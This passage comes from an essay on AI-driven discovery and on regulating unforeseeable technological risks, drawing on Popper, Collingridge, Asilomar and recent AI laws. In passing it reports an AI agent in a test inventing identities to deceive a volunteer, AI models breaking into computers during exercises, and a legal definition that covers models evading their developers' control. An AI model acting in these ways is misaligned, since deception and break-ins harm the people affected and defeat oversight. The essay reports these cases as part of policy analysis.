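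The account of the seeds is an explanation in the ordinary sense, because it describes how the numbers came about. It is also hard to vary, as Deutsch requires. Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so a wrong guess about the generator or the time on the clock would almost certainly give a different number. But the account explains one small event in the 1990s, whereas Einstein's theory of gravity applies to every star and planet.

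With the proofs it is harder to tell. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but not that the proof helps anyone understand why. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". By contrast, when a chatbot settled the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May 2026, after a straightforward query, experts described its method as "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. (The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.)

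OpenAI's description of the vortex explains why the outside force stays smooth. The quantities in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel each other precisely. We would have to read the agents' messages to find out whether they discovered the proof by thinking about this mechanism or somebody described it afterwards. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, which would take a person about 22 years to read at one a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

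None of these results is a new fundamental theory of nature, which is the achievement Altman had in mind. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* comes closest. It describes how GPT-5.2 Pro helped physicists show that gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, can interact in a way that people had long assumed to be impossible. This is a result about quantum gravity, but it is very far from a complete theory of it. One of the physicists, Alex Lupsasca, says in Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* that GPT-5 had reproduced one of his best papers in 30 minutes, which is impressive but not a new result, since the paper already existed.

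### Did the systems choose the problems?

In these cases, people had already chosen the problems. OpenAI's staff selected Navier–Stokes from a famous list, topologists had for decades asked the question named after Poincaré, and Valsorda had offered money for the origin of the seeds.

Another project shows people keeping a model on task. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a significant weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude did most of the research, while people supplied direction, computing power and extensive checking. In one of the prompts quoted by Willison (2026), a researcher complained that the models didn't try because they thought the problem was impossible. Another prompt reads "no we don't want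 to change the targets". Apparently Claude had suggested working on something else and the researchers refused.

Claude's result can count as a discovery even though somebody else set the problem. Rowland suggested the question about chlorofluorocarbons to Molina, who is still credited with helping to answer it. Deutsch's point, however, is that Molina could have declined the question and looked for a better one. The results of 2026 don't show whether an AI system could do this well, because nobody let the systems choose their own questions freely. A more informative experiment would give a system a library and no assignment, and test whether it came up with a question that mathematicians then wanted to answer.

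Deutsch could still deny that present systems are universal explainers. That wouldn't make them less able to discover something dangerous, because a person who wants a new weapon can choose the problem for them.

### What becomes harder to forecast

If AI systems create knowledge, Popper's argument applies to their discoveries as well as to human ones, so nobody can fully describe those discoveries in advance, even with another AI's help.

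OpenAI's staff were in this position in September. They didn't know whether fluids always stay smooth or can break down, so they asked some groups of agents to prove the first and others to prove the second. They could reasonably hope for an answer, but they couldn't have predicted what it would be, let alone described the vortex.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people can never accurately predict the decisions of a system that is smarter than any person. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. Like Popper's short argument, this is close to being true by definition, and it rules out only very complete predictions. A weak chess player, for example, can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict such a system's overall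 results, or do better than chance at predicting its actions.

Faster discovery also shortens the period over which a forecast is useful. Suppose that in some field an unforeseen discovery upsets forecasts once every 20 years on average, at random times. A ten-year forecast then has about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding such a discovery. If AI makes these discoveries five times as frequent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, the same as for a fifty-year forecast at the original rate.

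This makes assurances that AI will remain harmless as doubtful as detailed forecasts of catastrophe. Even someone who regards every AI discovery as a recombination of known results has reason to be careful, because a thousand results can form about 166 million groups of three, and nobody has checked them all for dangers.

AI can also find some of those dangers early. When Claude found HAWK's weakness, HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition, so no working system depended on it. If HAWK had already become a standard, a criminal with a similar model might have found the weakness first.

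## How can a danger be regulated before anyone can foresee it?

Governments seldom learn about a problem as early as cryptographers learnt about the weakness in HAWK. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described governments' usual position in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His summary, quoted in TU Delft's *5.2 Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance*, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. Once the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

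Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but could not have anticipated air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. The pollution is now well known, but changing cars also means changing the many other things that have grown up around them.

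Collingridge's claim about early ignorance resembles Popper's argument but is weaker, because it requires only that people know too little to justify a rule, not that they can know nothing. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that the dilemma is real but thinks governments have often escaped it. A new machine may do harm in a way that is already known, since "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". An engineer who knows what fuel a new engine burns can predict most of what will come out of its exhaust. Governments have had much more trouble when nobody knew how the harm worked, as with CFCs.

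Strong control can also make up for poor knowledge. Nobody can list every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, trained staff run them, and engineers can install several safety systems in each. If three systems each fail once in a hundred emergencies, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only once in a million emergencies. Parson expects AI to be harder to regulate. The term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

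### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to solve the dilemma by predicting harms better, so he looked for ways to keep technologies open to change. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Someone who orders one huge power station may wait ten years to find out that it was a mistake, and will have spent nearly all the money by then, whereas someone who orders a hundred small generators can stop after the third. But flexibility usually means giving something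 up, in this case the cheaper electricity that the huge station may produce if all goes well.

Acting on a mistaken forecast can also hide the mistake. Collingridge described energy planners who feared shortages and built enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. The plentiful electricity encouraged people to use more, so the forecast seemed to have been right.

Collingridge took much of his approach from Popper, who wanted governments to reform one institution at a time and adjust each reform in the light of its effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his reason: "the whole secret of scientific method is a readiness to learn from mistakes". In a passage in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper also advises reformers to avoid changes so large and complex that nobody can tell which cause had which effect. Which policies meet this standard isn't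 always clear. When Popper wrote his main political works in the 1940s, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reforms.

Croy raises the serious objection that developers have to decide how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes, which depends on how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor the air, or whether it would be worth it. Collingridge held that we can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system alone. For example, an engineer can measure how long a machine takes to shut down without knowing what will go wrong. Croy replies that this doesn't show that the flexibility is worth its price.

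Suppose a city can choose a flexible plan that costs 10 units more than a rigid one. If the plan turns out to be a mistake, the city will lose 20 units with the flexible version and 100 with the rigid one. Flexibility is worth the extra cost if the chance of a mistake is above one in eight (10 ÷ 80). So the city needs some idea of the odds, as Croy says, but it doesn't need to know what the mistake will be. It can estimate the odds from how often similar plans have failed.

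Small, reversible steps can also be too slow. Croy mentions the search for an AIDS cure as a case where giving up some flexibility to save time might be reasonable. Genus and Stirling accept that climate change, which seems to call for rapid and sweeping action, is a problem for Collingridge's approach.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many governments appeal to a precautionary principle when they don't understand a danger well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak version from the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. Under this version, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden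 of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In its strongest form, the principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Deutsch calls this strongest form blind pessimism, but his criticism does not apply to the Rio Declaration.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version of the principle. It still needs stating because people sometimes demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify a public warning, and still stronger evidence might justify restrictions.

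He rejects the strong version because it forbids every choice, including doing nothing. A government that keeps a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves some of them to die of the disease. Nuclear power is another example. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident will eventually have killed about 4,000 people, and that pollution from American coal power stations killed 13,200 in 2010 alone. On these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal stations with Soviet-style reactors, had three accidents like Chernobyl every year and still saved lives. Estimates of Chernobyl's toll vary widely, but anyone who opposed reactors as a precaution should have counted the deaths from coal too.

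Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that putting the burden of proof on companies makes them study the risks of their products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms from regulating and from not regulating are seldom equal. That is probably true, but someone still has to compare these harms, which takes some foresight about both.

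People who agree to be careful can still disagree about what being careful requires. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Officials could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the iron acetate would save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die regardless. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

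| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

If the officials want to avoid the worst possible result, they should do nothing, because treating the lake could lead to −17. If they want to limit how much they might regret their choice, they should treat the lake, because doing nothing could leave them 7 units worse off than treating it would have, while treating it could leave them at most 5 units worse off than doing nothing. The two rules lead to opposite choices, even though both are cautious and neither uses probabilities.

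### When the first error is final

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still correct it. This condition is the best reply to those who say that advocates of precaution ignore the dangers of not innovating. Parson counts the control of air pollution as a success, although governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before cleaning them up. But he adds that this approach works only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

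Delaying a drug can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for it, so irreversibility alone does not favour caution. The case for caution is stronger when society could not change course afterwards. A government that has delayed a drug can approve it next year and prevent further deaths. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, it might be impossible to stop them from spreading once someone released them. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that an ordinary person could follow to do catastrophic damage. Once such a recipe is on the internet, nobody can withdraw it. He quotes John von Neumann's advice to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" instead of a complete plan, which is good advice if people can recover from occasional mistakes.

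The case for waiting also depends on what people learn while they wait. Imagine a technology that will bring 10 units of benefit a year for the next 20 years if it is harmless, but has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful and bringing no benefit. The table shows the average result of releasing it now and of waiting two years.

| Loss if it is harmful | Release it now | Wait and find out | Wait and learn nothing |
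|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 185 | 171 | 166 |
| 1,000 units | 140 | 171 | 121 |

If the possible loss is small, waiting does more harm than good. If the loss is large, waiting is clearly better, but only if people find out whether the technology is harmful and cancel it if it is. If nobody can discover the danger during the delay, people lose two years of benefits and gain nothing, unless someone happens to invent a defence in that time. So a government that delays a technology should usually also pay for research into its dangers.

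### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to join DNA from different organisms and faced the risk of a mistake they might not be able to undo. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg put off the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that put DNA from animal viruses into them.

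In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace this moratorium. Nobody could say how likely an accident was, so the group agreed to sort experiments by their best guess of the danger and require stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms kept at low air pressure so that air would leak in but not out. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, later bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it couldn't find in the human gut.

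The conference also recommended postponing certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that might make a harmful product.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments with the usual laboratory bacteria were exempt. By then, biologists had tested some of their fears. In one set of experiments, they gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. They had also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't cut out, so a bacterium is unlikely to make working animal proteins by accident. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

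Asilomar is a good example of what Collingridge recommended. Curtiss's strain made mistakes less harmful, including ones no one had foreseen, and the NIH could loosen its guidelines without waiting for a new law. Parson thinks control was unusually strong because the danger came from research, which governments can influence through funding, and because the researchers formed a small, close-knit community. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

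The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that the scientists judged the danger correctly. Parson admits that humanity may have been lucky. The mouse experiments are better evidence, because they could have shown that the fears were justified. Containment also doesn't protect against somebody who releases an organism deliberately. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them.

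### How much foresight does each tool need?

Recent AI laws combine several tools, some of which require much more foresight than others. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of that year. The table begins with the tools that require the most foresight.

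| Tool | What lawmakers have to foresee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named use | The use, and why it is harmful | EU: reading workers' emotions |
| Tests for listed dangers | The kind of harm, and how to detect it | California: help with making weapons |
| Threshold of computing power | That danger grows with computation | EU: 10²⁵ operations; California: 10²⁶ |
| Audit | What a careful company would do | Illinois: every year from 2028 |
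| Incident report | What kind of event would be a warning | California: within 15 days; New York: within 72 hours |
| Liability | Who should pay for harm, and when | EU: makers of defective software |
| Emergency power | That something may go wrong | EU: withdrawing a model from the market |

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned uses such as scoring people by their social behaviour and reading emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. A ban can prevent a harm entirely, but only if lawmakers thought of the use. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose and had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. Lawmakers had to add those duties before they passed the Act in 2024.

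SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes dangers that nobody can foresee. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader in this respect because it asks companies to look for dangers beyond the four it names.

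Regulators can set a threshold for training computation without knowing what a model might do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or the economy, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. But better methods can reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, and nobody can know in advance what those methods will be. If they halve the necessary computation every year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years, which is well below California's threshold.

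Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. Auditors don't need to know much about the dangers to check whether a company keeps its safety promises. But a company may pass the audit without having done anything about a danger it never thought of.

Incident reports let other companies and regulators learn from one company's surprise, but somebody has to decide which surprises must be reported. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report deception by a model if the model deceives the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agent that invented identities in the AI Security Institute's test deceived an outside volunteer, so a developer would apparently not have to report a similar incident in California, although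 other developers would want to know about it.

Under liability law, a court can wait until the harm has happened. But the EU's product liability rules, which will cover software sold after 9 December 2026, exempt a company from liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. Without the defence, a company would have a reason to search for dangers that nobody has noticed yet, but this incentive is limited because the company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

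Emergency powers need the least foresight. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model that poses a serious systemic risk. This works if officials notice the danger in time and the company still controls the model. A recall can't retrieve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if people have already downloaded them.

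Lawmakers need the most foresight to prevent a harm, and tools that need little foresight mostly help after something has gone wrong. Containment is a partial exception. At Asilomar, biologists needed to know how an altered bacterium might escape, but not what it would do. Likewise, nobody needed to predict the break-ins by Anthropic's models to see a reason to cut the exercises off from the internet.

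### Testing Howell's argument

Howell's objection that risk management can't prevent unknowable harms is true of bans and of tests for listed dangers. She also thinks such rules can mislead people. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she gives the example of the man who had to walk in front of early cars with a flag. Lawmakers were worried about speed and runaway horses, but a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learnt to look out for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared when the flags were gone.

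Howell recommends rules for specific uses, ways to compensate people who are harmed, and possibly insurance. If outcomes are as uncertain as she says, rules for specific uses and insurance have the same problem as the rules she criticises. Lawmakers can't write a rule for a use that nobody has thought of, as the EU's first draft illustrates. An insurer needs some idea of the odds to set a premium, but nobody has records for a new AI system like those Frank Knight's champagne maker had for his bottles. An insurer could still limit the payout, but the victims of a very large accident would then bear the rest of the loss.

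Compensation after the event needs less foresight, and it may be the best response to harms that are limited in size. Howell also argues, fairly, that society will share the benefits of AI and might share some of the risk. But compensation can't repair a harm that kills most of the people who would be entitled to it.

Howell cites Stanford researchers' count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny fraction of all the times people used AI that year, as evidence that existing safeguards work fairly well. But the number of ordinary accidents is a poor guide to the chance of a rare disaster, and in 2023 AI agents were not yet breaking into companies' computers. The researchers could also count only recorded incidents, so anyone who wants to rely on such figures has a reason to support compulsory reporting.

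Her argument doesn't count against incident reports or emergency powers, because governments use them to discover and limit unforeseen harms, not to prevent them. It doesn't count against containment either. Some harms that surprise people could also have been discovered beforehand. For example, companies testing a model for one danger sometimes find another.

Howell makes a stronger argument when she warns that early rules may themselves do harm. Only large companies may be able to afford to comply, and rules designed to satisfy the most fearful people may stop useful inventions. New York and California reduce the first danger by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the rules.

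Regulators can make mistakes too, so Collingridge's advice also applies to the rules they write. Parson wants governments to act earlier and on weaker evidence, but only with rules that they can tighten or loosen as they learn more. He accepts that this would give unelected experts more power, which raises questions about who would hold them to account. Some measures would be particularly hard to undo. A government with the surveillance Bostrom describes, for example, could use it against anyone who wanted to abolish it.

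The AI Act's threshold is fairly easy to correct, since the Commission can change the number and also add individual models that fall below it. In California, a state department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but it can't make them itself. Even a bad rule can become hard to remove, because companies that have spent heavily on complying may come to like the way it keeps out smaller competitors. They would then have the same reason to defend the rule as carmakers had for defending the car.
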